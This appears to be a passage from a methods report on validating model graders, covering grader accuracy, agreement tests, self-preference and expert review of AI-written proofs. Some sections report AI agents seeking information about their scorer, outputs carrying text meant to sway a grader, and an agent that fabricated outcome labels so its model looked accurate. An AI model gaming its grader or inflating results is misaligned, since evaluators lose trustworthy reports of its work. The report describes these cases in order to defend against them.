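The network considers automated grading especially useful as a baseline or a first screening, with periodic human review. Its guidance doesn't cover expert assessments of specialised work, such as the trial analyses. The company can follow the general advice but can't cite it as support for letting a model grade alone.

### Choosing the test items

The representative sample that the network recommends would contain too few unsound analyses. If 96 per cent of the analyses are sound, a random sample of 50 contains about two unsound ones. The company therefore needs to add enough unsound analyses to measure specificity separately.

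It already has 40 gold items from testing its statisticians, half of them sound, but that is too few to qualify a model. If the model accepts 18 of the 20 sound items, its true sensitivity could be from about 68 to 99 per cent. If it accepts 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82 to 95 per cent. A reasonable test might use 100 sound and 50 unsound analyses, which would mean preparing 110 more.

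The company should adjust the model's instructions using analyses that are not among the 150 test items. If it tries 20 versions on the test items and keeps the best, part of that version's score will be luck.

### Agreement with qualified people

When experts disagree, no model can agree with all of them. A model's agreement with experts is therefore informative only when compared with how often the experts agree with each other.

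OpenAI compared an automated grader with human experts for GDPval, its 2025 test of AI systems on professional work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experts in each occupation chose the better of two pieces of work without knowing who had made them, and the grader tried to predict their choices. The grader agreed with the experts about 66 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other about 71 per cent of the time. Guessing would give roughly 50 per cent, so the grader's improvement over guessing was about three quarters as large as the experts'. OpenAI still didn't consider the grader reliable enough to replace them.

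Even matching people can be a low standard. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tests from records of AI agents at work. They cut each record just before the agent did something undesirable, such as retrying a failed job without reading the error log, and asked another model to continue. Three model graders scored each continuation from 0 to 5, and it passed if the average score was at least 4.

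Two people also scored each of 84 continuations. The panel of models agreed with a person on 81 per cent of the pass/fail verdicts, the same rate at which the two people agreed with each other. But people passed only 17 per cent of the continuations, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them 83 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.40 between the panel and people and 0.31 between the two people. Min and colleagues conclude that the panel is reliable, but it is equally fair to conclude that the rubrics left people a lot of room to disagree. The rubric fault that annotators reported most often was an unclear boundary between neighbouring scores.

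The panel was also more lenient than people. Its average score was 2.46, compared with 1.68 for people, and it passed 23 per cent of the continuations, compared with 17 per cent. The published percentages imply that, counting each person's verdict separately, the panel passed 17 of the 28 continuations that people passed and 21 of the 140 that they failed. Taking people's verdicts as correct, its sensitivity was 61 per cent and its specificity 85 per cent.

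This affects the scores more than the rankings. When the researchers counted an average of 3 as a pass, the pass rate on tests that required the agent to check something before proceeding rose from 8 to 27 per cent. But under every passing rule they tried, the same model came first and the same kinds of behaviour were hardest.

#### Endorsement after seeing the grade

Patel and colleagues had three annotators check the model grader in their business-school test. For each question, the annotators first wrote their own rubric and used it to score a model's answer. They saw the automated rubric and score only after that, and then said whether these were acceptable. All three annotators assessed the same ten answers.

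The annotators rated 96 per cent of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. But the correlation between the automated scores and those the annotators had given beforehand was only 0.54, where 1 means that both ranked the answers in the same order. Automated scores were within ten points of an annotator's score in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent between two annotators. The model grader was also 6.4 points more lenient on average.

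The annotators therefore endorsed many scores that were far from their own. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone who gave an answer 60 per cent may think 75 is also defensible, but it shows that calling a score "acceptable" rules out few alternatives. An annotator who reads the grader's explanation is also likely to focus on what it mentions, and can easily overlook an error it omits. Rejecting the score takes more effort, since the annotator has to find something wrong with it.

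An evaluator could measure this by secretly moving some of the scores by 20 points and adjusting the explanations to match. If annotators accepted 90 per cent of the altered scores, their accepting 96 per cent of the real ones would be very weak evidence that those scores were right. The scores annotators give before seeing the model's are better evidence, though ten answers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Patel and colleagues claim only that the automated scores point in the same direction as expert judgement and are suitable for tracking relative progress.

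The company's statisticians should likewise record their verdicts before they see the model's.

### The alternative annotator test

Figures such as a kappa of 0.40 don't tell an evaluator whether to use the model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items. If the company used three statisticians, it would work like this:

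1. Leave out one statistician, Anna, and treat the other two as the standard.
2. On each analysis, compare how many of the two agree with the model and how many agree with Anna.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as Anna, and how often she does at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract a margin from Anna's figure, because people cost more than a model, and test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the result.
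5. Repeat this for the other two statisticians, and correct for having run three tests.
6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of them, which here means two of the three.

Suppose that on 100 analyses the model is closer to the other two statisticians 12 times, Anna is closer 10 times, and they tie 78 times. The model does at least as well as Anna on 90 analyses, and she does at least as well as the model on 88. With a margin of 10 points, the model has to beat 78 (88 minus 10), and its 90 is far enough above that for luck to be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006).

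Calderon and colleagues tried six models, each with four ways of prompting, on ten sets of human grades. At least one combination passed on nine of the sets. With 24 combinations per set, some might have passed by luck, so an evaluator should choose one combination and test it again on fresh items.

#### A model that passes everything

When most items deserve the same grade, the basic test can pass a model that never catches an error. Suppose 96 per cent of the analyses are sound, and each statistician is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A model that calls every analysis sound would be closer than Anna to the other two statisticians on about 8 per cent of the analyses, and she would be closer on 3 per cent, so the model would pass easily. If half the analyses were unsound, Anna would be closer on about 37 per cent and the model on 5 per cent, so the model would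 fail. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version of the test for unbalanced grades.

The basic test also requires the same people to grade every item, which the company's ten statisticians don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human grades for each. It then replaces one of the three grades with the model's and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. The model passes if the fall stays within this limit in at least 95 per cent of the draws.

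The correction for chance makes it harder for a poor grader to pass this test. In the example where 96 per cent of the analyses are sound, alpha among the human graders would be 0.21. Adding the model that marks every analysis as sound would lower it to 0.08, well outside the margin, so the model would fail.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for a clear result. The researchers recommend the test only if agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any common judgement for a model to match.

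Each item needs at least three human grades, but the company's plan provides only two. A third grade on 100 analyses would take another 75 hours. Even then, the test would show only that the model can stand in for one statistician, so the company would still need gold items to find mistakes that all the statisticians share.

### Accuracy on each criterion

A model that grades well overall may be poor at one of the judgements that grading requires. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested models on single criteria. Their test, RuVerBench, has 2,458 yes/no checks on research reports and on records of AI agents writing code. The coding records average 49,400 tokens (the word fragments that models read), roughly the length of a short book.

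Two groups of people labelled every check separately. They agreed on 90 per cent of the checks, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per check.

In one example, adapted from a real case, graders had to check whether a coding assistant avoided disclosing its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key, but it named a hidden rule when explaining why. The model grader passed the response because the assistant had refused, while people failed it because naming the rule disclosed part of the instructions.

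Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. They calculate it for each type of check and then average the results across types.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
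| Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People, before disagreements were settled | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models were about as accurate as the human graders, but one model was best at grading reports and another at grading code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83 per cent on code overall, with 87.8 per cent on checks of an agent's planning and 72.1 per cent on checks of its tool use. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score might assign the model tool-use checks without knowing that it is less accurate on them.

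Real rubrics may be harder to apply than these results suggest. The researchers removed about 6 per cent of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and evaluators who haven't cleaned up their rubrics will still have such criteria in them.

Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of mistake a model makes. A score of 90 per cent could mean a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a specificity of 81 per cent, or the reverse. The first model would rarely reject sound work but would accept almost a fifth of unsound work. The diabetes company should therefore record both figures for each of its four judgements.

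### Reordering, rewording and repeats

A grade should depend only on the work and the rubric. If it also depends on which criterion the model reads first, it is partly arbitrary.

The simplest check on a grader that chooses between two answers is to swap their order and run it again. If it picks whichever answer comes first in 15 of 100 pairs, its verdicts on those pairs contain no information about quality, so the evaluator should count them as ties or send them to a person. Graders can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no ranking fits their choices. The company's grader marks one analysis at a time, so the company should instead change the order of the four judgements and of the files.

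The company should then have somebody reword the instructions without changing their meaning. If the grader passes 93, 95 and 97 per cent of the analyses under three equally reasonable versions, the choice of wording determines whether the system meets the 95 per cent threshold. The company needs clearer instructions, and until it has them it should report the whole range. Peng and colleagues found that wording mattered more for weaker models, and that checking several criteria at once was cheaper but less accurate.

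Repeated runs reveal random variation, which is usually the easiest of these problems to fix. The company could run the grader five times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that this kind of voting helps, but that each added vote helps less. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Graders often prefer longer answers regardless of quality. The company could test for this separately by adding two pages of accurate but unnecessary detail to some of the unsound analyses. The added length should not cause any of them to pass.

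### Self-preference

A model grader may give higher scores to its own outputs or to those of models in its family. Any bias is hard to measure because these outputs may deserve the higher scores, so the evaluator needs to know how other graders scored the same work.

Min and colleagues could measure whether models grade their own responses differently, because two of their three graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the nine models under test. For each grader, they calculated how far its scores were from the average of the other two graders' scores, separately for its own responses and for the other models' responses.

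On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol scored other models' responses 0.38 points lower than the other graders did, but its own only 0.16 lower, so it favored its own responses by 0.22 points. For Claude Opus 4.8 the difference was −0.01, which is no clear sign of self-preference. Because the panel averages three scores, GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference raised its own average by only about 0.07 points. No model's rank changed when its own grader was left out.

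Patel and colleagues checked for the same problem by having three small models, one from each family under test, grade the same answers. All three ranked the tested systems in the same order overall, which is reassuring, although they agreed on the order for only 35 per cent of individual questions. Neither study can detect a preference that all model graders share, such as one for the way models tend to write, because only human grades could reveal it.

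#### The AI Security Institute's framework

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a statistical framework from the AI Security Institute that can separate self-preference from other reasons for a high score. It treats each score as the sum of several effects:

score = average + grader + system + (grader × system)

The grader effect is how lenient a grader is in general, and the system effect is how good a system's work is. The last term is how much a particular grader departs from what the other two predict for a particular system. Self-preference would appear there. An example with invented pass rates shows how:

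| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader from family A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Grader from family B | 84% | 82% | 2 points |
| People | 85% | 83% | 2 points |

The model grader from family A scores system A 10 points above system B, while the other model grader finds a gap of only 2 points. Without human grades, nobody could tell whether the first grader favoured A or the second favoured B. The human graders also found a gap of 2 points, so the grader from family A is probably the biased one.

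The framework, which doesn't work directly with percentages, assumes a continuous hidden scale behind scores from 1 to 10. It estimates where each score begins on that scale, because the step from 3 to 4 may be larger than the step from 8 to 9. It gives a range of plausible values for each effect, and if the whole range is close to zero, the evaluator can treat the graders as equivalent in practice.

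Further terms can show whether graders reward length, or disagree more about some questions than others. Dubois and colleagues also use the framework to explain poor agreement. In one of their examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests very poor agreement. When they adjusted for each grader's general leniency, agreement rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better, but some had given lower scores throughout. An evaluator can adjust for a grader that is always strict, but an erratic one needs a better rubric or has to be replaced.

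The examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can find biases that were deliberately added, but not how common such biases are. The diabetes company may also have too few human grades to estimate many effects at once. It could avoid most of the problem by choosing a grader from a different developer than the one that made the system.

### Text that tries to sway the grade

An output can contain text meant to influence the grader, whether a person put it there or the system learned to produce it. METR reported that AI agents under test in July 2026 looked for information about how their scorer worked, so evaluators can't assume that a system won't try to influence its grading.

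The company should have someone outside the grading team add text that addresses the grader to copies of analyses whose correct grades it already knows, then compare the model's verdicts with and without the additions. Even one unsound analysis that passes because of the added text is a serious failure, because a system that discovered the weakness could use it every time. The company should keep the details of this test confidential and have a person review any real output that appears to address the grader.

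### How accurate is accurate enough?

Once an evaluator knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the score. The grader passes some good outputs and some bad ones:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

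true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes half of a system's outputs. The corrected pass rate is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 43 per cent.

If the grader treats all systems alike, these errors make real differences between systems look smaller but don't change their ranking. A true gap of 20 points would appear as 14. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two very different systems is better can therefore use a fairly inaccurate grader.

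Errors that affect only one system are much more harmful. Suppose two systems both have a true pass rate of 43 per cent, but the grader's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70 for one of them, perhaps because the grader and that system come from the same model family. That system would appear to pass 56 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, a gap of almost 6 points between equal systems. Correcting both scores with a specificity of 0.80 would widen the gap, giving 51 and 43 per cent. An evaluator comparing systems needs to measure the grader's accuracy on each of them.

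#### A threshold near the top of the scale

The diabetes company has a harder problem, because it wants to know whether at least 95 per cent of the analyses are sound. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the grader would pass only 90 per cent of a flawless system's work. If the grader passes 174 of the 200 analyses, or 87 per cent, correcting for its errors gives a rate of 95.7 per cent, which seems to meet the threshold.

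But this figure is very uncertain. Chance could move it by about 7 points in either direction because the sample has only 200 analyses, and by about 8 because the company estimated the sensitivity from only 100 gold items. The combined margin is about 10 points, so the system could be anywhere from 85 to 100 per cent sound.

Sensitivity matters so much here because almost all the analyses are sound, so even a small error rate on them produces many wrong failures. To keep wrong failures below one point of the score, the grader would have to fail no more than about 1 per cent of sound analyses. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to pass about 300 sound gold items without a mistake. People would need 225 hours to read each item once, compared with 300 hours to grade the real analyses twice, so the company would gain almost nothing by letting the model grade alone for a single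 evaluation.

#### Using the model to screen

The company could instead have the model grade all 200 analyses and give people the ones it fails. If 192 are sound, the model would fail about 26, including 19 sound ones. Two statisticians could grade those 26 in 39 hours in total and pass the sound ones. The model would also pass one or two unsound analyses, so the company would report that 96.8 per cent are sound instead of the true 96.

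This procedure always errs in the system's favour, because people never look at the unsound work the model has passed. With a specificity of 0.80, a system whose work was 95 per cent sound would score 96 per cent, so the company should require at least 96, and raise this to 97 in case the true specificity is lower than it measured. People should also grade a random sample of the passes. If 12 of the 200 analyses were unsound, the model would miss two or three, and a sample of 50 passes would catch at least one of them only a little more than half the time. The sample can therefore help detect a grader that has become much worse, but it can't settle a close result.

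### How many human grades a model can save

The company could also have people grade a random sample of the work and use those grades to correct the model's verdicts on the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that no method of correction can reduce the number of human grades needed for a given precision by more than half when the model grader is no more accurate than the system it grades.

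The reduction in human grades depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between the model's verdicts and the correct ones. If the model can grade as many outputs as the evaluator likes, the best correction multiplies the number of human grades needed by 1 − *ρ*². Halving that number would take a *ρ*² of 0.5.

Suppose the system is right on 96 per cent of the analyses, and the grader's verdicts are also right 96 per cent of the time. In the best case, the grader catches all eight unsound analyses in 200 and wrongly fails eight sound ones, so half of its 16 failures are wrong. *ρ*² is then 0.48, and 104 human grades would give the same precision as 200 without the grader. If the grader made eight mistakes but some of them were passing unsound analyses, the company would need more than 104. For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, *ρ*² is 0.17, and the company would need 166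 human grades.

The better a system is, the harder it is for a grader to be more accurate than the system. A grader that is right 90 per cent of the time is more accurate than a system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but less accurate than one that succeeds 96 per cent of the time. In the researchers' experiments, the savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

Model graders can still be useful for strong systems despite the theorem, because checking work can be easier than doing it, especially with a reference answer. A model that couldn't write a sound analysis might still recognise one more than 96 per cent of the time. The limit also assumes that people grade a random selection. The company's screening saves more because it gives people the analyses most likely to be unsound, but its score is only correct if the model misses as few unsound analyses in the real work as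 it did in the test.

### The qualification record

The company should write down what it tested and what the results allow the model to do. Otherwise somebody may later reuse the grader on cancer trials because it "passed validation". A record for the diabetes trials might look like this, again with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings, from a developer with no part in the system under test |
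| Instructions | The full prompt and the frozen rubric, with their dates |
| Domain | Completed diabetes trials, with reports in English and code in R |
| Validation sample | 100 sound and 50 unsound analyses, none of which the company used to adjust the prompt |
| Accuracy | Passed 90 of the 100 sound analyses and failed 40 of the 50 unsound ones; separate results for each of the four judgements |
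| Agreement with people | Result of the AltRA-Test on 100 analyses with three human grades each |
| Stability | Number of verdicts that changed after reordering, rewording and five repeats |
| Self-preference | Accuracy on the tested system's work compared with its accuracy on other systems' work |
| Attempts to sway the grade | No verdict changed |
| Permitted use | Screening only; people grade every failure, every "cannot tell" and 50 random passes |
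| Expiry | Six months after the test, or when the developer withdraws the model version |
| Person responsible | The evaluator who trains the human graders |

Some changes should trigger a new test before the expiry date. A new version of the grading model, a new prompt or a new rubric can change any of the results. So can a new version of the system under test, because it may make mistakes that the validation sample didn't contain. The company should also retest if people find more unsound analyses among the sampled passes than the record predicts, or if the share of failures suddenly changes.

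A developer may also alter a model without changing its name. To detect this, the company can run the same 20 gold items every month and compare the verdicts with the original ones. If more verdicts change than the recorded variation between repeats would explain, people should take over the grading until the model passes the full test again.

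## Grading work that few or no people can check

If a requirement's wording rules out every grader, the evaluator can reword it. But some work has only a few possible graders, however the evaluator describes them. Suppose the diabetes company's AI system handles dropouts with a new statistical method in 30 of the 200 analyses, and only four statisticians know when that method gives wrong answers. Relaxing the requirements would only add people who have to guess. A model grader wouldn't replace the four either, because one that is no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of human grades the company needs.

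The company's options depend on who can judge the work. That may be a few specialists, only the person who posed the problem or maintains the code, or nobody in the time available.

### When a few specialists can judge

In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) set AI systems ten questions from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had solved the questions but had not published the solutions. They posted the solutions online in encrypted form and unlocked them a week later.

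This first round had no official grades, so developers had to judge their own answers. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company published its answers on 14 February and at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct. By 20 February, comments from the organisers and other mathematicians had convinced it that the answer was wrong. It still thought at least five others were probably correct, and several remained under review. OpenAI had consulted experts, but it was assessing its own model and had picked the best of several attempts at some problems. Scientific American reported that experts began to question credible-looking answers almost as soon as the solutions came out, and that checking all the submissions properly would take days.

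The organisers graded the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 referees judged 39 answers from four AI systems to ten new problems. The author of each problem suggested referees from the field, and two or three referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it. The referees met at Harvard for two days, so each answer took about a day and a half of expert time.

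Referees could call an answer essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If they hesitated between minor and major revisions, the organisers asked whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone checking the correction. Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

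The referees' reports show why this job needed specialists rather than general mathematicians. One answer, about an equation with random noise, used a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere" in the technical sense. All three referees rejected the answer, and the organisers thought a non-expert would have struggled to find the mistake. Even specialists couldn't quickly settle another answer, which relied on a supposed fact that isn't in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, and the organisers decided to reject it.

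Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such small fields. One referee, Richard Schwartz, had posed the problem himself and complained that an answer cited older papers but not his own. The complaint was fair, because the answer followed his argument closely and reused his labels, but someone whose work a system has copied isn't a neutral judge of the result. The organisers had limited the possible damage with a rule that poor citations alone couldn't push a correct answer below "minor revisions". In the third round, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

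First Proof also had a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI donated to the project, which used company donations partly to give referees modest research funding, and OpenAI's model was one of the systems it tested. The donations came without restrictions, and the answers were anonymous, which made it difficult to favour a donor.

The third round also introduced negative scores for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a system should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure. The penalty saves specialists from reading bad guesses. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system answered nine of the ten problems correctly.

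### When only the author or the maintainer can judge

Some questions are so specific that the best judge is the person who has already answered them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 for model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

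These graders had spent months on the same questions. But they might have preferred their own approach, knew that an AI had written the papers, and were coauthors of the study. Some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Grading took days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers.

The rejections are still believable. The authors named specific faults, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and AI reviewers found many of the same ones. The authors also praised the literature reviews and the engineering, so they weren't simply hostile. Anonymous conference review isn't obviously better, since two committees reviewing the same papers for the NeurIPS conference disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

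The scores would mean more if another human team's attempt at the same question had also been graded. METR made this kind of comparison when it had maintainers review AI-written code. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and it didn't tell the maintainers which were which. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes. METR therefore divides the AI acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent.

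This correction is rough. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 per cent, which would correct the 34 per cent to between 43 and 63 per cent. The maintainers may also have recognised some changes that were already in their project.

A maintainer may reject good code because it doesn't follow the project's habits, and METR counted this as a valid reason. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It had them record how long each review took but reports no average. The original human-written changes averaged only about 17 lines, so larger ones could take much longer to review. In an earlier and smaller study, METR's own staff reviewed the code. This made it easier to find graders, but it was less clear what a maintainer would have decided.

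If an author of a paper is also one of the evaluators, other people should give the verdict. *ProofCouncil* (2026) presents an AI system's solution to an open problem that one of the paper's authors had submitted. The researchers sent the solution to three outside experts, who judged the result new and the argument likely correct. The author who had submitted the problem later checked the proof with them. This order is right because the experts formed their opinion before working with someone who had a stake in the answer.

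### When nobody can judge in time

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. No single person is qualified to judge them all. OpenAI has an interest in having the results accepted, and the outsiders who know the most about a result may compete with its author or have done the work it builds on.

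At the pace of First Proof's second round, grading 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of specialists' time. This estimate is rough, because the manuscripts may be longer or shorter than First Proof's answers, which were limited to 12 pages. Even half that time would be a lot to ask of researchers with their own work to do.

Grading a random sample would give a general idea of the quality much sooner. A meeting the size of First Proof's could grade 39 manuscripts. If 30 of them were correct, between about 60 and 90 per cent of the whole collection would probably be correct. Readers still wouldn't know whether any particular manuscript outside the sample was correct.

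### Splitting the work

The diabetes company can save its four specialists time by having them study the new method once and write down when it is valid, rather than grade whole analyses. Ordinary trial statisticians could then check whether each of the 30 analyses meets those conditions, whether the code is correct and whether the conclusions follow.

The company could also run the method on simulated trials in which it has set the drug's effect. If the drug does nothing, a standard test should find an effect in about 5 per cent of the trials. If the new method finds one in 30 per cent, it is unreliable, and the company can reject it without understanding why. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the simulated patients may drop out for simpler reasons than real ones.

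Someone still has to decide where to split the work and check that the parts fit together. First Proof's referees found that AI systems often explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, so the work should not be divided evenly. The specialists should start with the steps that are explained least.

People who check a part also need to know what the field takes for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a faulty AI proof for a problem in First Proof's first round. Specialists would assume that the groups in the problem are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, although this isn't true of all such groups. A model checking the proof step by step is likely to flag this assumption and miss the real error. The researchers had to state the assumption, and remove a second proof that depended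 on the first, before they could test whether the model would find that error. A specialist may therefore have to prepare the work before anyone else can check it.

### Formal proof

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a program checks every step and specialists don't have to read the argument line by line. But the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and that statement may not match what people meant. One answer in First Proof's second round proved a weaker theorem than the problem asked for. If the system had written that proof in Lean, the program could have accepted it even though it didn't answer the question.

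Somebody who knows the field therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. In *ProofLoom* (2026), a Lean expert and a model separately rated formal versions of research results from 1 to 7. If their ratings matched, that rating stood. Otherwise, a second expert decided. This takes little of the second expert's time, but any misreading the first expert shares with the model goes unnoticed.

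AI systems can now translate ordinary proofs into formal ones, and an article in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this is changing mathematics. Formal proofs now take much less work to produce, but a model that misinterpreted a question when it wrote the proof may repeat the error when it writes the formal statement. Formal proof also wouldn't help much with the diabetes trials, because a program can't prove that the company had a good reason for leaving a patient out.

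### Graders with a model's help

A model can read a difficult output first and point out possible errors to a human grader. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model compared AI-written proofs of Euclid's propositions with published ones and flagged 29 as wrong. Two authors with mathematical training confirmed 26 of the errors. The other three were false alarms. The model had marked down the AI's proofs of two propositions for leaving out cube numbers, which the published proofs covered although the propositions concern only squares.

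People therefore improved on the model's verdicts here. Showing that the model improves people's verdicts is harder, because its criticisms can distract them from errors it missed. Suppose that graders working alone catch 70 per cent of serious errors. With a model's help, they catch 95 per cent of the errors it points out but only 50 per cent of the rest. If the model finds 80 per cent of the errors, the graders catch 86 per cent overall. If it finds only 30 per cent, they catch 64 per cent, which is fewer than they would catch alone. With these invented numbers, the model helps only if it finds more than about 44 per cent of the errors.

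The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues listed many of the faults that the human graders considered most serious, but gave them no more weight than the many minor ones. The agent's own AI reviewer never accepted any of the agent's drafts. Since both final papers were bad, nobody could tell whether that reviewer could recognise good work or would reject everything.

Working with an AI model can also lead people to adopt its mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals an AI agent and half an hour to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left. By default, the agent made up these outcomes from the same variables it then used to predict them, so the model's accuracy was impressive but meaningless. Of the 15 trained models submitted, 11 had this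 fault. People with more expertise examined the agent's work more critically. The participants were producing an analysis under time pressure rather than grading one, so the study doesn't show how often graders would make the same mistake.

An evaluator should test a model's criticisms before showing them to graders. In *FaithSieve* (2026), experts marked the first wrong step in faulty AI-written proofs, so researchers could see whether a model had found the real error or objected to something harmless. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned First Proof's referee reports into a similar test, but kept only answers on which the referees agreed. A model could therefore do well on this test without being any help on answers that specialists disagree about.

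The diabetes company could have its statisticians grade half of their gold items with the model's criticisms and half without. When they grade the real work, they should again record their own verdicts before reading the model's criticisms.

### Planted errors

Gold items require somebody to know the correct grade for a whole analysis. A planted error only requires somebody to be certain that one particular change is wrong. The company can therefore use planted errors to estimate what its graders miss, even in work that nobody can check completely:

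1. Copy 20 of the 200 analyses and plant one serious error in each, such as leaving out the patients who stopped because of side effects.
2. Mix the copies with the originals, and give each copy to graders who haven't seen its original.
3. Count how many planted errors the graders find. Suppose they find 14 of the 20, or 70 per cent.
4. Divide the number of unsound analyses they found among the originals by that share. If they found 7, the estimated total is 7 / 0.70, or 10.

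The graders' verdicts would give the system a score of 96.5 per cent. The estimate suggests that the graders missed three unsound analyses and that the true score is 95 per cent, exactly the company's threshold.

But 20 planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. The graders' true success rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent:

| Share of errors the graders catch | Estimated unsound analyses | Estimated score |
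|---|---|---|
| 88% | 8 | 96% |
| 70% | 10 | 95% |
| 46% | 15 | 92% |

Even this range accounts only for chance in how many planted errors the graders catch. It is valid only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the graders catch 70 per cent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, 14 analyses are unsound and the system scores 93 per cent.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses both artificial and real mistakes. Of its 300 proofs for testing models, 38 came from a theorem prover, and some of these had random errors added. AI models wrote the rest, which contain mistakes the models made themselves. The company could likewise include real errors, as in its gold items. It still couldn't plant an error that nobody in the field recognises as one. It must also destroy the altered copies afterwards so that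 nobody mistakes one for a real trial analysis.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can settle questions that graders can't. A larger trial may show that a drug doesn't work, or a regulator may find a mistake in an analysis. For code, an evaluator could count how many accepted changes developers have to undo within a year.

Outcomes arrive slowly and are incomplete. A larger diabetes trial could take years, by which time the company would probably be using a different AI system. The company also wouldn't run larger trials of drugs that the system had wrongly dismissed, so it would mainly learn about drugs the system had wrongly endorsed. And a later trial can contradict a sound analysis by chance. The company should record its graders' verdicts now and compare them with later results, but it can't base this year's decision on those results.

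### Reporting work that nobody has graded

Suppose the four specialists aren't available before the company has to decide. Its statisticians pass 165 of the 170 analyses that use familiar methods and leave the remaining 30 of the 200 ungraded. The share of sound analyses in the whole set could be anywhere from 82.5 per cent, if none of the 30 is sound, to 97.5 per cent, if all of them are, so the company shouldn't report a single score for the set.

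The company can make a narrower claim instead. Of the analyses that use familiar methods, 97 per cent passed, so it could let statisticians sign those off but keep redoing the calculations whenever the system uses the new method. It would have to write this limit into its rules, because people could easily remember the 97 per cent and forget which analyses it covers.

Human graders need a "cannot tell" option too. In *RMA* (2026), mathematicians could mark a proof "inconclusive" if they couldn't establish whether a specialised claim was correct. But experts may disagree even about what they can check. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded 212 items from an AI agent's claims about quantum devices. The first expert judged 24 items unverifiable and the second judged 51, but they agreed on only 8. The first expert marked 32 of the second's 51 as correct.

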